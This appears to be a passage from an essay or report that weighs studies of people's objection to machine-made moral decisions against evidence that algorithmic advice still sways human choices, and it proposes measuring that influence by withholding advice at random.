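The two sets of findings are compatible because they concern different questions. Bigman and Gray, and Dietvorst and Bartels, mostly asked people whether a machine should make the decision. Krügel and colleagues gave people advice and left the decision to them. Someone can object to an algorithm choosing who gets a kidney and still be influenced by its advice, especially if they believe the final choice was entirely their own. Bigman and Gray found some sign that people object less when a machine only advises.

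Dietvorst recommends that organisations consider giving a person the final say in decisions with a clear moral impact, partly because people will find the result more acceptable. This may satisfy the public even if the person has little influence on the decision. In the experiment with the algorithm based on criminals' judgments, a human made every decision, but reversing the advice changed the share who favoured the friend by 21 percentage points. An organisation could measure how much the advice affects decisions by withholding it in randomly chosen cases, as the court in Dane County did with its risk scores, and comparing the decisions made with and without it.
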